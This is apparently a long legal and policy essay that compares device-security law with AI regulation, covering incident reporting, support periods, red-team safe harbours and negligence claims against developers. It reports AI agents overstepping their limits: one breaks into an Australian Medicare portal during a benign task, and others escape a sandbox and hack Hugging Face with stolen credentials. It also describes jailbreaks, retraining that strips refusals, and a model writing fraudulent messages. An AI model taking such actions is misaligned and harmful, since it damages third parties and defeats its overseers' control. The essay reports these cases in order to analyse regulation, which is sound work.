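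In 2024 Longpre and other researchers proposed two protections for people who test AI models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour is legal protection for those who meet stated conditions. Developers would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow the rules of disclosure. They would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, or would let an independent body review suspensions. The second protection matters because a promise not to sue is of limited use to a researcher whose account stays closed.

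Device law gives little protection to outsiders who find and report flaws. The UK rule requires manufacturers to publish a contact point but gives no legal protection to the people who use it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, people who report voluntarily take on no new obligations by doing so, and authorities must keep their information confidential. Neither provision excuses a researcher who broke the law to find the weakness. A lawmaker who wants outsiders to test hosted models would have to add that protection.

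Such protection needs limits, or fraudsters will claim to be researchers. It could reasonably require that testers harm no real person, take only the personal data needed to show the flaw, report promptly and give the developer time to respond before publishing. The studio behind the dating apps could not have met these conditions, because it used the model on paying strangers. Registering testers in advance would make them easier to tell from criminals but would exclude people who find a flaw by accident. Researchers can test open-weight models on their own machines without the developer's permission, so for these models they mainly need a contact point and freedom to publish.

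### What AI developers must report to governments

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. It took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 adds specific deadlines for developers that sign it.

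| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An attacker exploits a weakness in a product, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | A national response team and ENISA |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
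| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe | 72 hours | A new state office for AI and digital matters |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The deadlines look similar, but the events that trigger them are very different. Under Article 14, a single hijacked camera can require a report, even if nobody has lost money. The state laws mostly require one only after people have been seriously harmed. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reportable incidents under SB 53 include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially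 increases the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's law sets a similarly high bar. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That is about eleven times the number used to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The dating-app fraud reached at least 25,000 people but would probably not count under either state law. The theft of millions of passenger records probably wouldn't count either, unless somebody was hurt as a result.

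Copying Article 14's trigger word for word would produce too many reports. If every successful jailbreak by a criminal counted as an exploited vulnerability, a provider that received a million harmful requests a year and failed to block 3 in 1,000 would have to send 3,000 early warnings. The authority would learn little from most of them. A workable rule for misuse would set the threshold somewhere between a single bad answer and a catastrophe. It could require providers to report promptly when they find an operation with, say, more than 100 likely victims, or a new method that reliably defeats their safeguards, and to submit a yearly count of everything else.

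The state laws also keep the reports from the public, which protects details that criminals could copy but leaves victims uninformed. SB 53 does let members of the public report critical incidents, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the bill. A developer covered by several states may have to file several reports, whereas the EU's platform for devices passes one report to every country concerned. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

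### Testing the deadlines on the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates of the incident are unusually well documented and show what each reporting deadline could have achieved, although this was not a case of misuse, since nobody had asked the agent to attack anything.

Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's explanation of the breach. The company was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it discovered a way into the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no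 evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The break-in happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The team found it while reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the break-in, and 29 after.

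The next table shows when a first report would have been due if each deadline had applied, assuming OpenAI became aware on 12 August.

| Deadline | First report due | Days earlier than the actual email | Would the rule have required a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Cyber Resilience Act) | 13 August | 28 | Almost certainly not |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 15 August | 26 | No, and it was not in force |
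| 5 days (EU code, for serious cybersecurity breaches) | 17 August | 24 | Possibly |
| 15 days (SB 53) | 27 August | 14 | Probably not |

Article 14 would almost certainly not have applied, because the weakness was in the Australian portal and the model was not a product on sale in the EU. The definition of an exploited vulnerability also requires a malicious actor, and an agent that goes too far with an innocent task is not one. The two state laws are hard to apply because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near a catastrophe. The EU code comes closest to applying because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a break-in at a statistics portal outside the EU may not be serious enough.

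Even if all four rules had applied, OpenAI's reports would have gone to authorities in Europe, California or New York, and no rule would have required it to tell Services Australia. California may share reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and someone there might have told Services Australia. A rule meant to protect third parties should require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system directly, as well as an authority.

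A shorter deadline also would not have reduced the 55 days before August. OpenAI began its review only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so without that incident it might never have found the Medicare break-in. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a problem does not make the company look for problems, and may discourage it from looking if it fears being sued over what it finds. Lawmakers could also require developers of agents that can reach the internet to check activity logs for signs of unauthorised access within a set number of days.

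OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), after Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly criticised the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Article 14 addresses this problem by requiring a bare warning first and the details later.

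OpenAI's first account was still unreliable after the extra month of investigation. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A staged reporting system at least treats the first account as provisional.

More time was lost after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, much like the contact point that the UK requires device makers to provide. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. The contact point got the warning to the right team, but a daily check is slow for a break-in that has already happened. A rule on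 contact points could require an urgent channel for attacks that are in progress or have already happened, with staff who can respond at any hour.

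## Requiring fixes after release

Reporting a flaw protects outsiders only if somebody then fixes the product. Many of the cameras used against Dyn could not accept a fix. UK and EU lawmakers responded by regulating the support period, the time during which a manufacturer provides security fixes. The UK requires manufacturers to say how long this period will last, and the EU also requires them to deal with the flaws.

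### Publishing an end date or fixing the flaws

*The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* requires a manufacturer to publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, including an end date, in terms that a reader without technical knowledge can understand. The manufacturer may extend the period but may not shorten it.

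The regulations set no minimum support period, so a company could sell a camera with one month of support as long as it said so. They also apply only to hardware and software "capable of receiving security updates", so a company selling a camera that can't be patched doesn't have to publish a support period.

Publishing support periods may help buyers choose products with longer support, but it does little for third parties, because buyers have no reason to consider their losses. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had no current plans for a minimum support period for smart home technology (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same answer she pointed to the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which protects people who buy goods but not the strangers those goods are used to attack.

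The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further.

| Question | UK rule | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| How long must support last? | As long as the manufacturer chooses | At least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter |
| Must the product accept updates? | No | Normally yes, with automatic installation as the default where suitable |
| Must the manufacturer deal with a serious flaw during support? | The rule only requires a published period | Yes, without delay, and any security update is normally free |
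| How long must an update stay available? | No set time | Ten years from its release, or until support ends if that is later |

Five years is the minimum support period, but the European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that products such as routers and operating systems often stay in use for longer and should have longer support. A shorter period is acceptable for something like a contact-tracing app that people need only during a pandemic. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can set a minimum for a type of product if authorities find that its support periods are inadequate.

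Manufacturers do not have to patch every flaw, because the duty depends on the risk. In the Commission's example, a smart home hub that a stranger can take over remotely probably needs an immediate patch. If a router contains faulty code that it never runs, the manufacturer may only have to record the problem and remove the code in the next regular update. If a hardware flaw is very dangerous and nothing can adequately reduce the risk, the manufacturer may have to withdraw the product from sale or recall it, but the Commission expects this to be exceptional.

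### When support ends or the manufacturer closes

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission clarified in its July 2026 guidance on the Act that the duty to report attacks continues after support ends, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not.

Suppose a manufacturer puts 10,000 cameras on the EU market in January 2028 with five years of support, and another 5,000 identical ones in January 2030. Support for the first batch ends in January 2033, though shops may still sell leftover cameras from it after that. The second batch needs its own support period, until at least January 2035. If a botnet starts exploiting a flaw in both batches in 2034, the manufacturer must report the flaw and warn owners, but has to deal with it only in the newer cameras. The same patch would probably work on the older ones at almost no extra cost, so a lawmaker could reasonably require the manufacturer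 to offer it to everyone.

Devices sold before 11 December 2027 get even less protection. Their manufacturers must report attacks, but they must fix flaws only if someone substantially modifies the product after that date. The Commission notes that a company may be unable to investigate a flaw in an old product because the staff who knew the code have left or the tools to run it no longer exist. A report can still help third parties if the authorities use it to warn internet providers, which can then find and quarantine infected devices.

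A manufacturer that is closing must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, the users. Once it has closed, nobody has to write new fixes, because importers and shops do not take over its duty to provide updates. But if only the supplier of a component closes, the company that sells the finished device must replace the component, disable the affected function or write a patch itself.

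A lawmaker could require manufacturers to deposit their source code with an independent body, along with the keys that make a device accept an update. Another company could then keep issuing updates if the manufacturer closed. But somebody would have to pay that company, and a thief who stole the keys could send malicious updates to every device.

### How long support lasts and whether owners install updates

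The consumer group Which? has repeatedly compared support periods with how long products last. Before the UK rule took effect, it approached 119 brands and found that hardly any came close to supporting products for their expected lifespan, according to City AM's *Why your ‘smart’ TV will only last two years*. HP guaranteed updates for its printers for three years, although their estimated lifespan is 13 years, according to DIGIT.

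A simple calculation shows what such a gap means for outsiders. If people buy a product at a steady rate, every unit lasts L years and support lasts S years from purchase, the share of units in use without support is

(L − S) / L

If printers last 13 years and get three years of support, 10/13 of those in use, or 77%, are unsupported. Five years of support would lower that share to 62%, and seven years, which Epson offers from the date of purchase, would lower it to 46%. Printers do not all last exactly 13 years, and an unsupported printer is not necessarily vulnerable. But if manufacturers treated the EU's five-year minimum as a maximum, most long-lived devices would still be unsupported.

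The UK rule has not produced full disclosure either. The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security* reports that Which? surveyed more than 120 brands after the rule took effect and found that 23% had no published policy on minimum support. An earlier survey of more than 220 brands had found that most either offered only short support or had no published policy. That result combines two failings, so it can't be used to measure how much disclosure improved. TechSpot reports that the US Federal Trade Commission examined 184 devices and also found that many companies did not disclose how long support would last.

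In the UK government's manufacturer survey, *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, some manufacturers said they found it hard to commit to a date because of complex global supply chains and small differences between the UK and EU rules. The supply-chain problem is real, since a camera maker may depend on a chip company for part of each fix. But the maker can ask the chip company for a longer commitment before it builds the camera, which a buyer or a victim cannot do.

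An update also protects nobody until it is installed. There is less evidence on installation than on support periods. In the Dutch study described earlier, people often failed to work out whether a device's own software was up to date. The study did not measure how many households install updates, but it suggests that if owners had to look for updates themselves, a duty to publish them would leave many devices without them.

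Automatic installation avoids this problem, and the Cyber Resilience Act makes it the default for most consumer products. Owners can still opt out, and the manufacturer is not responsible if they do. That limit on responsibility is reasonable for cameras, because few owners have any reason to refuse a security fix.

### Changing or withdrawing a hosted model

A hosted model needs no installation by its users, so a fix or a withdrawal takes effect with the next request from every customer.

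In June 2026 a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Riegler and colleagues recount that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the order about three weeks later, on 30 June, once researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the models' safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also had to accept conditions, including reporting malicious activity.

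The withdrawal was more complete than any camera recall could have been, but it also took the models away from every legitimate customer, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found were fairly simple and that other public models could find them too. If that is right, the withdrawal caused a lot of disruption to prevent little harm. A regulator needs a way to judge that before it acts, and a narrower measure, such as blocking one function or group of customers, may often be enough.

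Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The Cyber Resilience Act generally excludes software that people only use remotely, as Orrick explains, so its duty to provide fixes usually doesn't cover a chatbot in a web browser, even though the chatbot's provider could meet such a duty more easily than a device maker could.

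AI rules could still follow the Act's approach to subscription software. When software stops working at the end of a subscription, its support period can end then too, because nobody can use it anymore. The rules could similarly require the provider of a hosted model to maintain its safeguards for as long as it offers the model, rather than for a fixed number of years.

Many providers offer several versions of a model at once. Under the Act, a software company may fix only its latest version if users of older ones can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for new equipment. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, notes that ordinary testing does not count as an additional cost. The same rule would suit hosted models, with some notice for customers whose products depend on an old version. Without that rule, a criminal could keep using an old version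 with a known weakness.

### Why blocking a harmful prompt differs from fixing a bug

When a manufacturer corrects a faulty line of code, attackers usually can't exploit that flaw again, however they word the command. But if an AI developer blocks one harmful prompt, the model keeps the underlying ability, and a different prompt may still elicit it.

Suppose a fix stops 95% of the ways to reword a jailbreak, and a criminal tries 60 of them. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is

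1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same fix is much more effective on a hosted model, because the provider may notice the failed attempts and close the account long before the sixtieth. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can try as often as they like without anyone seeing the failures.

A broader fix can also damage legitimate uses. Honest programmers often make the same request that led to the June withdrawal, which was to read some code and repair it. A filter that blocked every such request would stop the jailbreak but make the model useless for much of its ordinary work. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep security fixes separate from changes to a product's functions where they can. This is often impossible with a model, because training it to refuse one kind of request can change how it answers others.

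A duty to fix jailbreaks therefore has to depend on risk, as the duty for devices does. Anthropic has worked with partner companies to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much harmful ability the jailbreak adds, how widely it works, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result with similar effort. A regulator could require quick action on high scores and leave the rest to routine updates. But the scale is an early draft from a company that such a rule would bind, so someone independent would need to check the scores.

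### Fixes for downloaded models

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone replace the old one. Many honest users will switch, and so may companies that host the model for customers, which can spread the improvement widely. A person who intends misuse will keep the old version. Automatic installation works for cameras because owners who miss an update are usually careless or badly informed. It would not stop someone from deliberately keeping an old model, because anyone who controls a copy can disconnect it from the internet or remove the updater.

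Withdrawing the model has the same limit. A developer can delete the official download, and an authority can order it to do so, but neither can remove copies from private machines. Rules that restrict supply must therefore apply mainly before publication.

It is all the more important that the original safeguards last after publication. Trained refusals do not last well because, as Williams and colleagues reported, people can cheaply retrain a model to remove them.

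It seems to be harder to add knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train models. The models substantially resisted later retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, 30 times the amount assumed in the earlier example of removing refusals. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with a question.

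This approach suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It would do little against romance fraud, because models don't learn to deceive lonely people from a separate body of text. A developer would have to remove ordinary conversation, persuasion and fiction, and the model would lose most of its usefulness.

Even a lasting safeguard covers only the model. In 2026 Riegler and colleagues built a system that combined a small open-weight model with handmade tools for searching code for known patterns and checking the results. The system found all nine weaknesses the researchers had planted in a test program. Without the handmade tools, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by making the program crash. Because the weaknesses were planted, the result is limited evidence about attacks on actual companies. But it does show that a developer can underestimate a model by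 testing it without the tools that other people may add.

### What could replace a recall

The most direct substitute for a recall is the test proposed earlier, in which the developer trains away the model's refusals before deciding whether to publish its weights. The developer should also test the model with good tools and compare the result with what people can already download.

Such tests cost small laboratories relatively more than large ones. If a full set of tests cost $300,000, it would add 0.3% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 60% to the cost of a university's $500,000 model. If lawmakers ignored this difference, mainly large companies could afford to do open research. To avoid this, lawmakers could exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already public, or pay for shared testing facilities.

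Staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. The developer first offers the model on its own servers, perhaps to selected partners before the public, and publishes the weights only after a period without serious trouble. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted early access to a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to make that model generally available, so the case shows how a developer can limit early access, but not how it should decide when to publish weights.

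Delaying the release of weights hinders researchers, who often need them to study how a model works internally or to test a new safeguard. Access through the developer's servers is a poor replacement, because the developer chooses who gets in and can change the model during a study. Riegler and colleagues tested two hosted models in January 2026, and newer versions had superseded both by the middle of the year. Other researchers can repeat an experiment on downloaded weights for as long as someone keeps a copy. A staged release could reduce the harm to research by giving independent researchers secure access to the weights early and setting a date for deciding whether to publish them.

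Filtering information about dangerous viruses out of the training material also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines, and researchers cannot use it to study how models handle such knowledge. A developer could publish only the filtered version and keep an unfiltered version on its servers for verified users, although small laboratories might struggle to maintain both.

None of these measures will catch every danger before publication. When one appears later, the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair people's copies, but it can still warn them. Under the Commission's guidance on old devices, the duty to report continues after the duty to fix has ended. The law could similarly require a developer that learns of a serious new misuse of its downloaded model to tell the authorities and the likely targets. For example, a bank that knew criminals were using the model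 to imitate its staff could change how it checks callers.

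## Letting third-party victims sue for lack of care

A regulator can fine a manufacturer for shipping cameras with a shared password, but the fine does not repay anyone whose website went offline when attackers hijacked those cameras. A victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. The standard claim is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take the reasonable care they owed the victim. Judges developed negligence case by case, so it can apply to a new product without a new statute.

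The victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Each point has to be shown to be more likely true than not, and the claim fails if even one is not.

### Where the victim of a hijacked device tends to fail

Suppose an online shop sues a camera manufacturer because a botnet that included its cameras knocked the shop's website offline.

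The shop has trouble showing that the manufacturer owed it a duty of care, because the two had no dealings with each other. English courts first look for a type of case in which judges have already recognised a duty. If the situation is new, they ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship, and whether it would be just and reasonable to impose a duty. In *Smart Device Manufacturer Liability and Redress for Third-Party Cyberattack Victims*, Nash (2023) found no case in which a court had held that a manufacturer had a close enough relationship with a stranger harmed by a criminal using its product.

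Breach is the easiest part. By the Hand formula, a careful manufacturer would have given each camera its own password.

The shop's next problem is that a criminal carried out the attack, and courts usually treat someone else's deliberate crime as breaking the link between the defendant's carelessness and the victim's loss. The shop must also show that it would have avoided the harm if the manufacturer had been careful. Suppose the manufacturer made 5% of the 24,000 devices that attacked Brian Krebs's website, and every device sent the same amount of traffic. Without the manufacturer's devices, the attack would have reached about 592 gigabits per second instead of 623. The site would probably still have gone down, so the manufacturer could argue that its carelessness made no difference, and so could every other manufacturer.

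Even a shop that overcame all these obstacles might recover nothing, because its loss is purely financial. Courts readily compensate injuries and property damage, and the lost wages or repair bills that result. They often refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Judges worry about unlimited liability, since one careless act can cost thousands of businesses money. Sony's lost revenue is a pure economic loss.

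American victims face much the same obstacles. According to *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, many commentators doubt that such claims can succeed because of the economic loss rule, the difficulty of proving that software is defectively designed, and a criminal's intervening act.

### The route through known, unfixed flaws

Nash proposes a narrow way around these obstacles. A manufacturer would count as careless if it failed to fix a publicly known flaw within a reasonable time. It would have to pass on available patches for somebody else's software and write patches for its own. It would not be liable for flaws that nobody had discovered.

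Suppose a flaw in a camera's software becomes public in March and a patch is available in April. Under this proposal, victims of a botnet that exploits the flaw in February have no claim, but victims of an attack in October may have one if the manufacturer has still not passed on the patch.

Limiting the claim to known flaws makes the attack easier to foresee. Criminals scan the internet automatically for vulnerable devices, so a manufacturer can expect them to find an unpatched one. Nash describes one outbreak in which attackers used an unpatched flaw to add about 33,000 devices to a botnet in 31 hours. By August 2022, a Japanese government programme that checks home connections had found about 189,000 devices reachable from the internet, 52,000 of them with weak logins.

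Nash relies on *Breslin v Corcoran*, a 2003 Irish Supreme Court case, to deal with the criminal who comes between the careless party and the victim. A man left his car running while he went into a coffee shop, and a thief drove off in it and injured a passer-by. The owner did not have to pay, because the court thought he could not reasonably have foreseen what the thief would do. But one judge, Fennelly, explained that a careless person may be liable if the other person's act was "the very kind of thing" they were bound to guard against, and harm was likely if they didn't. An automated scan of a new camera is close to certain, unlike a thief happening to pass an open car.

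The victim would also be suing the manufacturer for failing to act, and the law does not usually make people pay for failing to stop somebody else from doing harm. In *Robinson*, a 2018 case about the police, the UK Supreme Court approved a list of exceptions, including one for a defendant with "a special level of control" over the source of danger.

The Irish Supreme Court considered the same exception in 2020, after University College Cork sued the electricity company that runs two dams upstream. The university argued that the company should have lowered the water before the floods of November 2009. The court asked whether the burden of a duty would be reasonable compared with the benefit to the people at risk, and whether judges could define the duty precisely enough. Nash argues that a duty to fix publicly known flaws passes both tests, because only the manufacturer can change the device's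 code and it can look up what to fix in a list of those flaws.

The argument about control is weaker for cameras that cannot accept updates, such as many of those used against Dyn. Their manufacturer had no control over them after the sale, so a victim would have to argue that it was careless to sell them in that state. Nash also expected new security laws to help victims by showing what care the law demands of manufacturers. The UK rules help less than Nash expected because they do not require fixes, though a victim could still use a manufacturer's broken promise of updates as evidence of carelessness. An Irish victim will be better off once the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to deal with flaws applies in December 2027.

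The proposal also leaves most of the financial loss uncompensated. Nash cites estimates that a denial-of-service attack costs a small or medium-sized business $120,000 to $218,000 in emergency expenses, such as security services and extra capacity, plus $7,000 to $84,000 in lost business for every hour offline. He accepts that the lost business is pure economic loss and argues for recovering only the emergency expenses, so Sony could recover none of its lost revenue. A shop that spent $150,000 on its defence and lost $40,000 an hour for ten hours could recover at most $150,000 of its $550,000 loss.

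Even the emergency expenses may not be recoverable. Nash compares them to an English case in which acid leaked onto a ship's deck and the cleaning cost was recoverable even though the deck was unharmed. The comparison is strained because acid stays on a deck until someone removes it, whereas a flood of traffic leaves nothing on a server once it stops.

Nash argues that no rule of UK or Irish law makes a victim's claim impossible, but he does not say that the victim would probably win. As of 2023, he had found no victim of this kind who had recovered damages from a device manufacturer, and no consumer who had won a claim over a device's poor security.

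Buyers have also had trouble suing. Carlton Fields, a US law firm, describes a suit in which car owners accused Ford, General Motors and Toyota of selling vehicles that could be hacked. The court dismissed it because a risk of future hacking was not an injury. Unlike those owners, the victim of a botnet has not even bought anything from the defendant.

### The same elements for a misused AI model

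The duty of care is easier to establish against an AI developer when the harm is physical. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), US law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, which covers everyone a company foreseeably puts at risk. A patient injured because criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's network would not need prior dealings with the developer to be owed this duty.

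But a defendant usually has no duty to stop other people from committing crimes. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes an exception for a defendant who actively increased the danger. The patient would have to persuade a court that releasing the model increased the danger, and the developer would reply that it had only failed to stop a criminal.

Breach is harder to prove against an AI developer than against a device maker that used a shared password. A court would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and developers do not agree on how much testing or monitoring is enough. According to Choi, the court would expect a developer to know the common techniques but not the latest research. Following the industry's usual practice would help the developer's case but not decide it, since a whole industry can be careless. Choi suggests that courts might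 instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by whether they followed an established practice in their field.

A developer sued for lack of care is in a weak position if it skipped a safety test that all its competitors run, and in a much stronger one if it caught the misuse and acted on it. For example, the people who paid to write to invented personas on the dating apps would have to show that a careful provider would have noticed the studio sooner than Anthropic did.

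Their loss is also purely financial, apart from any distress, which many courts do not compensate on its own. A minority of US courts allow claims for economic loss if they can limit the number of claimants, and Choi notes that courts have often made an exception for data breaches. That exception may help the airline passengers whose records the suspected ShinyHunters criminals accessed, although the airline is a more obvious defendant than the model's developer.

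*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This might help the dating-app customers, because the model itself wrote the deceptive messages, though in a role the studio had assigned it. It would do less for the victim of a criminal who used a model to translate a letter or fix software, tasks that would be innocent if someone else had asked.

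### Warnings, test results and flagged accounts

A developer is generally not liable for misuse that it could not have foreseen. But AI developers often warn the public about misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues think these warnings will make it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both published accounts of fraudsters using their models, so they could not say they had never heard of such fraud, whereas a camera manufacturer in 2016 might have said that about botnets.

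A general warning shows only that the developer knew a kind of harm was possible, while a test before release can show that the developer knew what its own model could do. If the test found that the model could help somebody break into a hospital, and the developer released it with safeguards it knew were weak, the test result is evidence of breach as well as foreseeability. For an open-weight model, this evidence would include a test of the model with its refusals trained away. Choi thinks a developer has a better case when somebody has retrained its model to behave very differently, but that argument is weak if the developer had tested for that same change.

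A provider that has flagged an account has even more specific information, because it knows who may do harm and often how. Suppose a provider's monitoring flags an account on 1 March for impersonating a bank in messages. An employee confirms on 3 March that the messages are fraudulent, but nobody closes the account until 20 March. One person loses $8,000 to the fraudster on 2 March, and another loses the same amount on 15 March.

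The first person can argue only that the provider should have worked faster. The second can point to a dated record of what the provider knew, and only the provider could have closed the account. This is the closest AI equivalent of a manufacturer leaving a publicly known flaw unfixed, and the argument about special control is stronger here than for most cameras. A court could still reject both claims because both people suffered only financial loss. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to flag, so a claim against it would have to focus on the decision to publish the model.

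A court may refuse to hear a case even if the harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some US courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society. States could differ on whether to allow similar suits against AI developers.

### Proving that a safeguard would have helped

Many victims would never get to argue about foreseeability, because they would not know that a criminal had used AI. Someone whose bank login is stolen through a phishing message can see that money is missing, but not that a model wrote the message. The provider may have a record of the criminal's conversation, but the victim has to know which provider to ask.

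A victim who does find the right provider must prove that a missing safeguard would probably have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, a filter for requests about breaking into networks would have prevented 5 of 20 intrusions a year, after allowing for criminals who switch to another model.

Each victim can therefore show only a 25% chance that the filter would have prevented the harm, and needs to show more than 50% to win. Unless some victims have evidence about their own attackers, all 20 lose. The provider then pays nothing, even though the filter was worth having. A regulator could require the filter without proving which five victims it would have protected.

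### The Hugging Face break-in and the suits against OpenAI

The best-known AI case of 2026 involved no criminal user. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the AI had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated. It then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness to get into Hugging Face's servers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

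If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, there would be no criminal between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. OpenAI could argue that nobody can predict exactly what such an agent will do, but Choi considers that a poor defence because the developer only has to foresee the general kind of harm. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar scenario, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing and the worm escapes the developer's systems and damages machines around the world.

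Ramakrishnan would make such a claim even easier. When a model does something very similar to a crime or a deliberate wrong, he would let the case go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Hugging Face would still need a recoverable loss, and a court might treat the cost of investigating the break-in as a purely economic loss.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He argues that the company's practices are a "public nuisance" under state law because they endanger the public, and that OpenAI misled people about safety. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

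A negligence claim requires an injury as well as dangerous behaviour. Bonta's case, which has only just begun, rests largely on the danger to the public, so he may avoid the argument over what Hugging Face lost. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. These remedies could protect future third parties but would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

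At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone. They allege that the chatbot harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. Only the allegation about hurting or killing others concerns third-party victims, and the plaintiffs are states rather than victims. A person attacked by a chatbot user would have a physical injury, so the rule on economic loss would not bar a lawsuit. That person would still have to show that the developer owed a duty to prevent the attack and that the chatbot's answers made a difference.

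### Whether lawsuits discourage developers from looking for risks

A negligence case depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and the evidence that helps a victim comes largely from the developer's own work. If a test reveals a danger, the report can become evidence against the company, so the company may prefer not to run the test or write the report. Van der Merwe and two colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, raised this problem in 2024, and Ramakrishnan later made it a central objection to relying on lawsuits alone. Ramakrishnan finds it especially worrying because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their newest models.

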